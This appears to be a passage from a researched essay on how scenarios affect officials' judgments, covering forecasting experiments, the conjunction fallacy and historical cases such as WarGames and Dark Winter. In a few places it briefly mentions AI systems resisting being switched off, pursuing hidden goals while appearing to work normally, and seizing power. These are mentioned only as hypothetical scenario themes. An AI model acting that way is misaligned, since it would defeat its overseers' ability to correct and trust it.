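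A few days beforehand, each expert answered a questionnaire on whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert one of up to four scenarios about the future of freight and sent them a brochure describing it. In the morning, the experts who shared a scenario watched a video about it and discussed what the region would need. They divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. Then they answered the questionnaire again. In the afternoon, everyone heard about all the scenarios and how each investment had done in them, then answered the questionnaire a third time.

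At an ocean port, experts considering 15 investments changed 288 of 404 judgments after the morning session. A change "in favor" could mean switching from no to yes, becoming surer of a yes or becoming less sure of a no.

| How the group rated the investment in its scenario | Changed in favor | Changed against |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 39 | 23 |
| Neither | 75 | 81 |
| Wasteful | 22 | 48 |

Experts who changed their minds mostly moved toward investments that did well in their scenario and away from those that did badly. A workshop on 16 investments at a state transport department gave similar results.

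The number of changes means little by itself, because the workshops had no control group and people who answer the same question twice, on a scale with 14 possible answers, will often answer differently anyway. The direction of the changes is better evidence, but the same experts rated an investment in the scenario and then reconsidered it, so a persuasive colleague could have influenced both answers. Each expert also supplied up to 15 of the 404 judgments, so the judgments are less independent than the statistical tests require. Because the scenarios were randomly assigned, a cleaner test would compare how experts with different scenarios judged the same investment, but Phadnis and colleagues do not report that comparison.

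Experts were less likely to change the judgments they had been most certain of. At both workshops, they changed about 36% of these, compared with more than 70% of the rest. Part of this gap comes from the scale, because someone already certain of a yes cannot become surer. Still, the officials a scenario writer most wants to persuade may well have firm opinions.

### The effect of showing only one scenario

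If these results hold more widely, showing an official a single scenario will make her favor whatever works in it. Suppose the benefits director reads only Open Frontier, in which hackers can take her AI agents offline. She will probably want more clerks who can calculate payments by hand. If she reads only Transformation Economy, in which unemployment pushes up the number of claims, she will probably want faster ways to check payments. Either choice could be sensible, but whoever picked the scenario will have partly made it for her.

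A branch scenario with two endings only partly solves this, because both endings follow from the same opening. In *AI 2027*, both assume very fast progress, so a policy designed for slow progress would look wasteful in either.

The workshops dealt with the problem by separating investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none from those whose value depended on the scenario. That is a good reason to show officials several scenarios, though Phadnis and colleagues do not report whether the afternoon session undid the morning's shift in judgment.

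Phadnis and colleagues did find that experts chose more flexible plans after seeing several scenarios. In the third workshop, at a federal transport agency, 27 experts chose a strategy for each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings. The least flexible option was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure. The share of answers favoring specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, while the share favoring the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. The experts could see on the questionnaire how flexible each option was, so after a day discussing different futures, they could probably guess which answer the organizers expected. The researchers suggest that half the answers still favored specific projects because American infrastructure was in such poor condition that some experts wanted to start building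 whatever the future held.

### Did the experts become less confident?

Phadnis and colleagues found no overall change in experts' confidence after scenario workshops, although advocates often recommend scenarios to correct overconfidence. At the state transport department, experts were "highly certain" of 158 out of 343 judgments before the workshop and 157 after it. At the port, average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. The overall figures barely moved even though experts changed more than half of their individual answers at both workshops.

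Two earlier experiments with students had found effects in opposite directions. In Paul Schoemaker's 1993 study, business students gave wider ranges around their estimates of quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure. In a 1996 study by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek, psychology students who had read scenarios were more confident than a control group in their long-range forecasts of things like world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Phadnis and colleagues point out that only the second study had a control group and the business students knew more about their topics.

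The three results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured confidence in different things. A planner can become less sure how much cargo will arrive in 2040 but stay just as sure that the port needs a new rail line. A drop in confidence is also good only if people were overconfident, and nobody will know for decades which of the port's investments were wise.

### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

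Forecasts of nearer events can show whether scenario thinking makes people more accurate. In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence community began a forecasting tournament. One of the competing teams, which included Philip Tetlock, built an experiment into it, and Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report the results. In the first year, they randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to one of three conditions:

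- Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and make sure that their probabilities added up.
- Probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.
- The remaining volunteers had no training.

Each course took about 45 minutes. The volunteers then forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of the year. Overall, those with probability training were the most accurate, followed by those with scenario training. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

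| Forecasters and period | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, first week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| In teams, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams, middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| In teams, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Scenario training seems to have helped forecasters most in the first week a question was open, when they had the least information, and hardly at all midway through. That would make sense if imagining more possibilities is most useful before the news has ruled any out, but Mellers and colleagues did not test this pattern. Working in a team made a larger difference than either training course.

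*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis of the same year, found no difference between the two courses. It included only individual forecasters who had attempted more than 30 questions. Scenario training improved their scores by 11% over no training, and probability training by 10%. This comparison is more open to selection bias, because trained volunteers tended to attempt fewer questions and so were more likely to miss the cutoff. The analysis included 152 untrained forecasters but only 119 and 113 from the two courses. Results from later years can't show which course was better, because the team stopped teaching scenarios separately.

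The tournament is the best evidence that scenario thinking can improve judgment, but it is weak evidence about the effect of reading a scenario. The volunteers learned to generate their own possibilities, and part of the course was about probability. Questions stayed open for about three months on average, while AI scenarios usually describe events years away. The volunteers were well educated (two-thirds had some postgraduate training), but they had no policy to defend. However, Chang and colleagues say the course closely resembled training that intelligence analysts already received.

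### AI experts and a vivid scenario

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether reading changes the minds of people who know AI well. Of 1,090 people invited, 111 took part, mostly academic researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after one of four randomly assigned readings:

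- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, chosen as a vivid, emotional scenario of the near future
- an explanation of AI risk by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about the dangers of other technologies
- a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention human extinction and served as the baseline.

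Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was not statistically significant, and the scenario did no better than the other readings. Readers found Russell's explanation the most convincing.

Field may be right to suggest that experts hold stable worldviews that a short text cannot shift, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, which is far too few to detect an effect as small as the 0.12 SD the NATO scenario had on the public.

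The experts' complaints are still useful to scenario writers. One expert dismissed the reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Two others objected to extrapolating from past improvements in computing, which suggests that a scenario can lose expert readers if they doubt the trend it starts from. The survey predates the AI advances of 2026, so some of those experts may now find the trend easier to accept.

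Many of the experts had little knowledge of AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Those who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated. Field takes this as a sign that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity, though people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. If Field is right, even AI experts may learn something from a scenario that explains why a system would resist its developers.

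### Stories for legislators

Advocates often advise one another to tell lawmakers a story. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) tested that advice on 623 US state legislators in late 2019. Some read a story about a Denver couple who cannot find affordable childcare and the state policies that would help. Others read a plain argument for the same policies, the argument with a shorter version of the story, or nothing.

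The story did not increase support for the policies. Legislators who read it were less willing to act than those who read nothing, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.23 SD. The scale measured how likely they were to discuss the policies with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask a staffer for a brief. The drop was barely statistically significant, and willingness did not differ significantly between readers of the story and readers of the plain argument. But readers of the story agreed less than readers of the argument with statements in favor of the policies, and more with statements against them. The drop in agreement with the favorable statements was larger among Republicans.

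The same messages had worked on the general public that autumn. The story raised support across party lines and worked better than the plain argument among the people least inclined to agree. This contrast is the most direct evidence that results from the public may not carry over to officials. Winett and colleagues can only guess at the reasons. Most of the legislatures had recently debated childcare, so members may have been thinking of their own voting records. Party also mattered far more than any message. Republicans' support was almost three points lower than Democrats' on the seven-point scale.

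Dodson and colleagues found a similar problem with 331 elected local officials in 2022. They tested four briefs on how zoning rules could reduce obesity. The story brief roughly resembled a branch scenario. It followed people in similar situations who lived under different rules, one in an area zoned only for single-family houses and the other in a mixed-use area. Only 32% of its readers agreed that it gave local governments a strong reason to act, compared with 59% for a conventional brief and 42% for one that combined a story with clearly presented risk figures.

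The story held readers' attention no better than the conventional brief, and 37% of its readers said they were likely to use the brief they read, compared with 43% for the conventional one. With about 80 people in each group, the difference in likely use could easily be chance. The lack of evidence may have bothered the officials more than the story did, since 92% said that data on their own area were important in deciding what to work on. A scenario written for a city council could therefore include the council's own caseload and staffing figures.

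What accompanies a story can also matter. In *How narrative focus and a statistical map shape health policy support*, Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2016) gave state legislators stories about places where people struggle to buy healthy food. Adding a map of the problem made a difference when the story was about one person, but not when it was about a whole community.

Stories can get legislators to pay attention to AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave expert information or only described the think tank. In a summary on The Living Library, the researchers report that stories raised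 engagement by 30% compared with the basic description, about as much as expert information did. Ethical and economic versions of the emails worked equally well.

The researchers call the stories persuasive, but they measured whether someone clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar. A legislator or an aide can click on a story and then reject its argument. The results are therefore consistent with the childcare and zoning trials. A story may get an official to open a document without convincing her of its recommendations. The stories may also have done better because AI was probably a newer topic than childcare for most legislatures.

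### Clicks, ratings and votes

Researchers have mostly measured what officials notice, understand and say they will do. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers* describes an early example, a 2011 trial in which Ross Brownson and colleagues emailed legislators, legislative staff and senior state administrators one of four briefs on breast cancer screening. Each brief was built around either a story or data, and the researchers asked recipients whether it was clear and held their attention. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) recorded how much legislators engaged with material on childhood trauma. Economic evidence with local figures increased engagement only among Democrats.

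None of these trials measured whether a story changed a vote, a budget or a rule. Phadnis and colleagues told their experts that the agencies would consider their advice, but did not track which investments the agencies made. Stated intentions are a poor substitute, because an official can easily tell a researcher that she will probably use a brief, and may then forget about it.

Researchers can run experiments on real legislation. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned members of a state legislature to receive research on pending proposals. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he had met about 75 legislators, with briefings prepared on 16 bills, to see how the information changed their positions. Because each legislator could get a briefing on some bills and not on others, 75 legislators offer up to 1,200 comparisons. Researchers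 could repeat the experiment with a branch scenario in place of half the briefings, then record who sponsors and votes for each bill.

The effect of scenarios on agency budgets and rules is harder to test with randomized experiments. A government may decide only once whether to let AI agents pay benefits without a human check, which leaves researchers no second decision to use as a control.

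## Do vivid scenarios make unlikely events seem likely?

An official who takes a scenario seriously may still end up worse informed if the story makes the event seem more likely than it is. Psychologists have known since the early 1980s that added detail can have this effect even on professional forecasters.

### An invasion of Poland

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations, both in 1983. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports average estimates of 0.14% for the suspension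 alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

Those estimates cannot both be right. If 1983 could be repeated 10,000 times, the second group's estimate implies that an invasion followed by a break in relations would happen 47 times. Relations would therefore break down at least 47 times, and more if something else, such as a spying scandal, sometimes caused the break. The first group's estimate implies only 14 breaks.

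Each forecaster saw only one of the two statements, so no single forecaster made a contradictory judgment. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the experiment, notes that this also rules out the common excuse that people take "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". Someone who sees both statements might read it that way, but these forecasters had no cue to do so.

A better objection is that the mention of Poland was useful information. It pointed to a route to the crisis that the first group may not have considered, and a forecaster who learns of a new route should raise her estimate. On this view, the first group's 0.14% was too low. Tversky and Kahneman allow for this, concluding that people overestimate events that fit a good story, underestimate events that don't, or both. The experiment can't show which is true. The longer statement more than tripled the estimate but left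 it below half a percent, so it didn't make the crisis seem likely.

### Why detail persuades

An added detail can never make a story more probable, but it can make the story easier to believe by explaining what happens in it. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a randomly chosen man, Mr. F., was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Of the students, 58% wrongly chose the second answer. When the question replaced Mr. F.'s age with that of an unrelated Mr. G., which does not help explain the heart attack, only 29% made the mistake.

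Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred than how likely the two are together. A break in relations would have been quite likely after an invasion of Poland. Thinking of this raises people's estimate of the chance that both would happen, even though the invasion itself was improbable.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the finding that he was a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did, although this version excludes killings for revenge or in self-defense. Adding a motive seems to persuade most when the motive is believable but would not have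 occurred to the reader.

A good branch scenario is full of motives like that. If managers in a story override their safety staff because a rival is two months behind, readers can check whether the reason makes sense, which they couldn't do with a bare claim that the managers did so. But the reason also makes the override feel more probable, and an author can't easily have one effect without the other.

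Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios favor outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. If a plan has seven steps, and each has a 90% chance of working once the earlier ones have, the plan has about a 48% chance of succeeding. A reader of a hopeful story may overrate that chance because each individual failure looks unlikely.

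Tversky and Kahneman wrote their problems to produce errors, so the error rates don't indicate how often officials make the same mistake at work.

### Imagining an outcome

A story may not need to explain an event to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning then rated his victory as more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. Asking some students to also explain the result they had imagined made no further difference.

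Carroll interpreted this to mean that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. In his other experiment, students who imagined a good season for a champion college football team were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game than students who imagined a bad season, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ.

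If ease of imagining matters, trying to imagine something hard to picture should make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012; first published in 1985) found that imagining a disease made people think they were more likely to catch it when it was easy to picture, and less likely when it was hard to picture.

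Scenarios about AI could therefore make a risk seem either more or less likely than it is. Most people can picture hackers shutting down a benefits office, but they may struggle to picture an AI system that pursues a hidden goal while appearing to work normally. A clumsy story about such a system could leave them less worried than no story at all. Parents who read letters from a good future in 2050 also came to think that future less likely, though nobody knows whether this was because they found it hard to imagine.

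### Tetlock's branching exercises

The students in these experiments had no special knowledge of the topics. Philip Tetlock tested whether scenarios would help specialists. He used political experts whose predictions he had collected over almost 20 years for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had found that "foxes", who draw on many small ideas and change their minds readily, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Consultants sell scenarios as a cure for closed minds, so one might have expected hedgehogs to benefit most.

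One exercise was about whether Canada would break up, and another was about the Japanese economy. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts in the Canadian exercise gave probabilities for the basic question and for many branches. The branches combined separatist election wins, the result of a Quebec referendum, economic downturns and different levels of bitterness.

When outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility, their probabilities must add up to 1. The experts' probabilities did so for the basic question, but for the branches they added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' added up to 2.09. According to Econlib (2006), an economics website, foxes who specialized in the topic were the worst affected. A specialist can see how Alberta might react if Quebec left, which probably makes that branch harder to dismiss. Hedgehogs scoffed at the odder possibilities,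 which protected them from the error.

Suppose an expert gives Canada a 15% chance of breaking up and an 85% chance of staying together. She then considers eight ways it could break up and gives each a 5% chance, because none seems impossible. Those add up to a 40% chance of breakup, but she still feels 85% sure that the country will stay together, so her probabilities now total 125%.

Econlib also reports that the exercises led experts to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. This is weaker evidence against scenarios than the totals are, since a total of 1.58 is wrong whatever happens. A method that makes change seem more likely will look bad whenever change doesn't happen, even when it nearly happened, as in 1995, when Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point.

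The figures come from people rating dozens of branches, so they do not apply directly to a minister reading a single story such as *AI 2027*. They are more relevant to workshops in which experts generate futures together. Organizers of these workshops would most want to invite open-minded specialists, whose judgment may suffer most.

### Worst cases

Many scenario writers avoid these errors by giving no probabilities, but officials then need another way to decide how much a scenario matters. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, argues that officials often judge a scenario by how bad the outcome would be. Frightened people tend to confuse being vulnerable to something with being likely to suffer it. A few exotic disasters can then distract officials from a larger number of ordinary risks.

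The main historical example comes from the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for surprise encouraged governments to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely. Kanwisher's count is good evidence of what RAND's analysts wrote about, but it is harder to show that their scenarios, and not the speed of the missiles, put the weapons on alert. The example is still a useful warning for AI, because officials who read about losing a race by two months might race harder and so increase the risk of losing control of the technology.

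Montgomery and Nelson's other example is the "one percent doctrine", under which US officials treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty. They blame this thinking for the excessive alarm about Iraq's weapons programs.

The best reply is that people also make the opposite mistake, as Montgomery and Nelson accept. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FBI and the US aviation regulator received warnings about aircraft being used as weapons but did not act on them because they thought the plot highly unlikely. In effect, they treated a small probability as zero. A scenario can make such an event concrete enough for someone to ask what it would cost to prevent.

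Both mistakes come from not multiplying the size of the loss by its probability. If there is a 1% chance of losing $200 million, and only money counts, removing the risk is worth up to $2 million. An official who follows the one percent doctrine would pay up to $200 million, and one who rounds the chance down to zero would pay nothing.

MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* cites a 2021 study by Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues, who found that people judged the risks of the pandemic more accurately after an exercise that combined facts with imagined consequences. This is some evidence for presenting scenarios alongside estimates. But the researchers could compare people's beliefs about infection with real data, and no such data exist for an AI system escaping its developer's control.

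Montgomery and Nelson also want scenario writers to change as little as possible about the world and avoid heroic assumptions about technology, such as machine-learning methods that don't exist yet. The rule is sensible for institutions, since armies and ministries adopt new systems slowly. But applied strictly to technology, it would have stopped an author in 2020 from describing AI agents that could finish a week's software work by 2026. An official who relied on scenarios that followed the rule would have been unprepared when such agents arrived.

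Montgomery and Nelson's example of an exotic distraction is the story of an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips. They list an AI that deliberately seizes power among the "more likely dangers" that this story crowds out, so the paper does not dismiss stories about hostile AI in general.

### Do shared stories narrow the options?

Even when readers judge a scenario's probability correctly, it can mislead them by making them forget that other choices exist. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) make this argument in *The Stories We Govern By* about three groups with competing stories about AI. In their account, people worried about human extinction favor centralized control, while "accelerationists" reject regulation because they expect technology to solve most problems. Critics of AI's present harms generally support regulation, but some think the harms are too deeply rooted for reform to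 work. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each group presents AI's path as already fixed, which leaves governments with fewer options to consider.

Oldenburg and Papyshev use one text per group as evidence: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute. A close reading can show what the writers assume, but not which options a government considered or dropped. Two of the texts also fit the argument poorly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for international action to halt or strictly control AI development, which would be pointless if the path were fixed. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves say that the Distributed AI Research Institute's text does not treat AI as inevitable and defends people's right to refuse it.

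A 2022 study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany found that all four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive. It suggested that countries could find such promises hard to abandon, because money already spent creates pressure for results. But a 2023 study of 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI law found many conflicting views of what AI is and how far law should guide it. Lawmakers who consult widely will therefore hear more than one account of AI, though they may not act on what they hear.

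The argument is strongest where a set of scenarios shares an assumption. Both endings of *AI 2027*, for example, assume very fast progress, so a reader could study every page and never consider that it might be slower.

Defenders of scenarios answer that the remedy is to present contrasting ones. FARSIGHT, a futures magazine, argues that anyone informing the public about the future should present at least one mainly positive image and one mainly negative one, or several more nuanced scenarios, because no single image of the future can be considered scientifically valid. The transport workshops give this some support, since experts there chose more flexible plans after seeing several scenarios. But Montgomery and Nelson point out that decision-makers given several scenarios may still fix on one, or find it even harder to tell which is more likely.

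### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

The best results come from changing how people give estimates. In another version of the heart attack problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. They then tried asking separately for the share of men over 55, and using numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages.

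| What students estimated | Share who made the conjunction error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, including the share over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, including how many were over 55 | 11% |

A scenario writer could copy this by asking officials to imagine 1,000 ways the next five years could go, then asking in how many of them AI takes over most AI research, in how many managers override their safety staff, and in how many both happen. If the last number is larger than either of the others, the estimates are inconsistent. However, the students were estimating something countable, and none of them had to judge an unprecedented event.

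Showing readers a separate probability for each path can make the outcome seem less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some also read that seven kinds of flea could carry it, and others read this along with the probability for each kind, such as 8%. Those who saw the separate probabilities judged the infection less likely, even though everyone had read the same total. In their experiments, adding another unlikely path could make an outcome seem less likely when it had become more likely.

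Separate probabilities are therefore better for finding an author's mistakes than for informing her readers. A minister who reads that three routes to an override have chances of 12%, 4% and 2.5% may feel that the total is less than 18.5%. Stating the total doesn't fully solve this, since Karmarkar and Kupor found the effect even though their participants had seen the total.

Probabilities must sum to 1, but adjusting them to do so did not repair the damage in Tetlock's exercise. Collins reports that after experts adjusted their totals, the foxes' accuracy had fallen to the hedgehogs' level. The adjustment hides the inflation without removing it, as the invented expert on Canada shows. If she divides all her probabilities by 1.25, they add up to 1, but her estimate for a breakup is still 32%, more than double the 15% she started with. She would probably do better to write down the 15% before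 she looks at any branches, and to give a reason for every point she adds later.

Adding more branches is risky without such a check, because a long list of branches inflated the experts' totals. The scenario course in the later forecasting tournament combined branches with other safeguards. Volunteers learned to question their assumptions and to consider best and worst cases. According to Mellers and colleagues, the course also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 1. These volunteers forecast better than people with no training, which suggests that the safeguards can work together. The researchers did not test the parts separately, so we can't know whether stating assumptions helped on its own.

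The evidence that adding a rival scenario would help is mostly indirect. Carroll's students became more likely to predict whichever winner they had imagined, so imagining both might cancel the effect, but he did not test this. The two stories would also have to be about equally convincing, because a frightening failure paired with a vague success could leave readers more worried than before.

A fair rival to the benefits agency story would begin with the same backlog and the same decision to drop the clerks' sign-off. The software update introduces the same error in the spring, but an automatic check compares each payment with the previous month's and stops the run within a day. If the director finds both stories believable, she can't choose between them by how they feel. She could ask her staff how many past updates contained errors, and who or what caught them.

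## Did earlier scenarios and exercises change government policy?

The trials on officials measured only clicks, ratings and stated intentions, so evidence on whether scenarios change policy has to come from history. In historical cases, it is easy to give a scenario too much credit. Suppose the benefits director reads a story about unchecked payments in January and restores the clerks' sign-off in March. The story's writer will probably claim a success, but the director may have acted because auditors found a thousand wrong payments in February.

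A claim of influence is convincing if it passes four checks:

- A record shows that the decision-makers saw the scenario.
- Policy changed soon afterwards.
- A document connects the change to the scenario.
- No other cause explains the change better.

A scenario may have affected policy even if no record shows it, since officials don't write down everything that influences them. The policy may also have been a bad one, even where records show that a scenario led to it.

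### Reagan and two films from 1983

In the film *WarGames*, a teenager hacks into the US military's computers from his bedroom. President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on June 4, 1983, according to The War Zone's *War Games The Film That Inspired Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. The journalist Kaplan (2016) recounts that Reagan then described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Agencies exchanged memos and studies, and 15 months after asking his question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security.

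The *WarGames* case passes the first check, and it passes the second if 15 months counts as soon. Whether it passes the third depends heavily on Kaplan's account. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy, but both it and The War Zone rely on Kaplan, so they add little evidence. A 1983 memo that mentioned Reagan's question would add more.

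Earlier warnings from experts are another possible cause. BRG's *Nervous System*, a consultancy's article, mentions people inside the National Security Agency (NSA) who had been warning of the threat for some time. The engineer Willis Ware had worried about computer security for over a decade, according to /Film's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie*. The warnings and the film probably both contributed. The warnings alone had not led the president to act, but Vessey could hardly have answered within a week if nobody had studied the problem. The film most likely moved a known problem up the president's agenda.

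There is a weaker case that *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas, changed government policy. About 100 million Americans watched it on November 20, 1983. Admirers credit it with turning Reagan toward arms control and the missile treaty he signed with the Soviet Union in 1987.

Reagan watched a tape of the film on October 10 and wrote that day, in *Diary Entry* (1983), that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. On November 18, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that his administration would "take it over" and say it showed why "we must keep on doing what we're doing". His secretary of state, George Shultz, was due to appear on the same channel right after the broadcast.

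The entry for November 18 also mentions another possible cause, a military briefing Reagan had just attended on the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack. He found it "most sobering". That same day he and Shultz discussed setting up a small group of Soviet experts to help open channels to Moscow, because he thought the Soviets were "paranoid about being attacked". That could be an early sign of a softer policy, but he doesn't connect it to the film. The diary is good evidence that the film upset him, but he fitted it into what he already believed, and there is no evidence in the diary that it changed his policy.

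### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

On June 22 and 23, 2001, former senior officials played the National Security Council in a simulated smallpox attack at an air force base near Washington. The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* describes three meetings that covered two weeks of the outbreak, with former senator Sam Nunn playing the president. The players had 12 million doses of vaccine for a country of 280 million people, and by the end the organizers projected 3 million infections and 1 million deaths.

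Tara O'Toole, one of the main designers, says the aim was to shock influential people in Washington. Pitt Med, the magazine of the medical school she later joined, reports that Vice President Dick Cheney saw the tapes soon after the September 11 attacks and asked for a briefing, and that the government ordered new vaccine within a week of the briefing. That account is more dramatic than the purchase records. The figures below come from a press release by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2001).

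| Date | Event | Doses of new vaccine on order |
|---|---|---|
| September 2000 | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) signs a contract for delivery by 2004 | 40 million |
| June 2001 | Dark Winter takes place | 40 million |
| September 2001 | The CDC enlarges the contract and moves delivery up to late 2002 | 54 million |
| November 2001 | HHS signs a second contract | 209 million |

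The order "within the week" was probably the September change, which added 14 million doses to a contract the CDC had signed nine months before the exercise. That first contract was already worth $343 million, according to CIDRAP's *Acambis wins new contract to supply 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine*.

The much larger November order came after September 11 and the anthrax mailings. When Health Secretary Tommy Thompson announced it, he told reporters there had been "considerable discussion since September 11" about smallpox as a weapon (PBS, 2001). The National Academies' *Policy Context of Smallpox Preparedness* also ties the expansion to the events of 2001, and notes that little is known about how the most senior officials decided on smallpox vaccination.

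The best sign of Dark Winter's influence is Cheney's position on vaccination. The National Academies cite press reports that he favored vaccinating people widely before any attack because he doubted HHS could do it fast enough during one. Dark Winter was designed to teach a similar lesson, but he could also have drawn it from the anthrax letters.

The organizers may also have influenced policy from inside government. D.A. Henderson, who founded the Johns Hopkins center where Dark Winter's designers worked, was running HHS's Office of Public Health Preparedness by November. KFF Health News' *HHS to Select Smallpox Vaccine Contract Winner* attributes the new urgency to his warning that former Soviet scientists might be helping other countries turn smallpox into a weapon. If so, Henderson's government job may have influenced policy more than the exercise did.

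The sources also disagree about how much of the old vaccine was usable. Pitt Med reports that most of the 12 million doses turned out to be useless. HHS counted 15.4 million doses, said they had kept their potency, and expected to dilute them to make at least 77 million. HHS had a reason to sound reassuring, but if it was right, the shortage central to the exercise was less severe than the players thought.

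Dark Winter may have sped up or enlarged an order for smallpox vaccine, but the CDC had already decided to buy new vaccine, and the 2001 attacks better explain most of the increase. A larger stockpile was also not clearly better. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* warned that buying 140 million doses could use up money needed for quarantine and public education, and that giving them would take 23 million hours of work.

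### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, officials rehearsed their response to Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months later. Pam's influence is better documented than that of either film or Dark Winter, although people usually remember it as an ignored warning.

*Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on Katrina, traces the exercise's history. Louisiana's planners began work in 1999, after a real hurricane narrowly missed New Orleans. They asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for money in August 2000, but FEMA didn't respond at the time. The project then stopped and started for years, partly because FEMA moved staff to homeland security after September 11. When money came through in 2004, FEMA thought the proposal was too expensive, so the state cut six of the exercise's 14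 topics.

One of the six was evacuation before the storm. Witnesses told the committee that other studies and plans already covered it. That may be true, but the omission left a serious gap. In her opening statement at the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), Senator Susan Collins said the state also left out the possibility that the levees would break, as they did in Katrina. In the exercise, water only flowed over the top of them.

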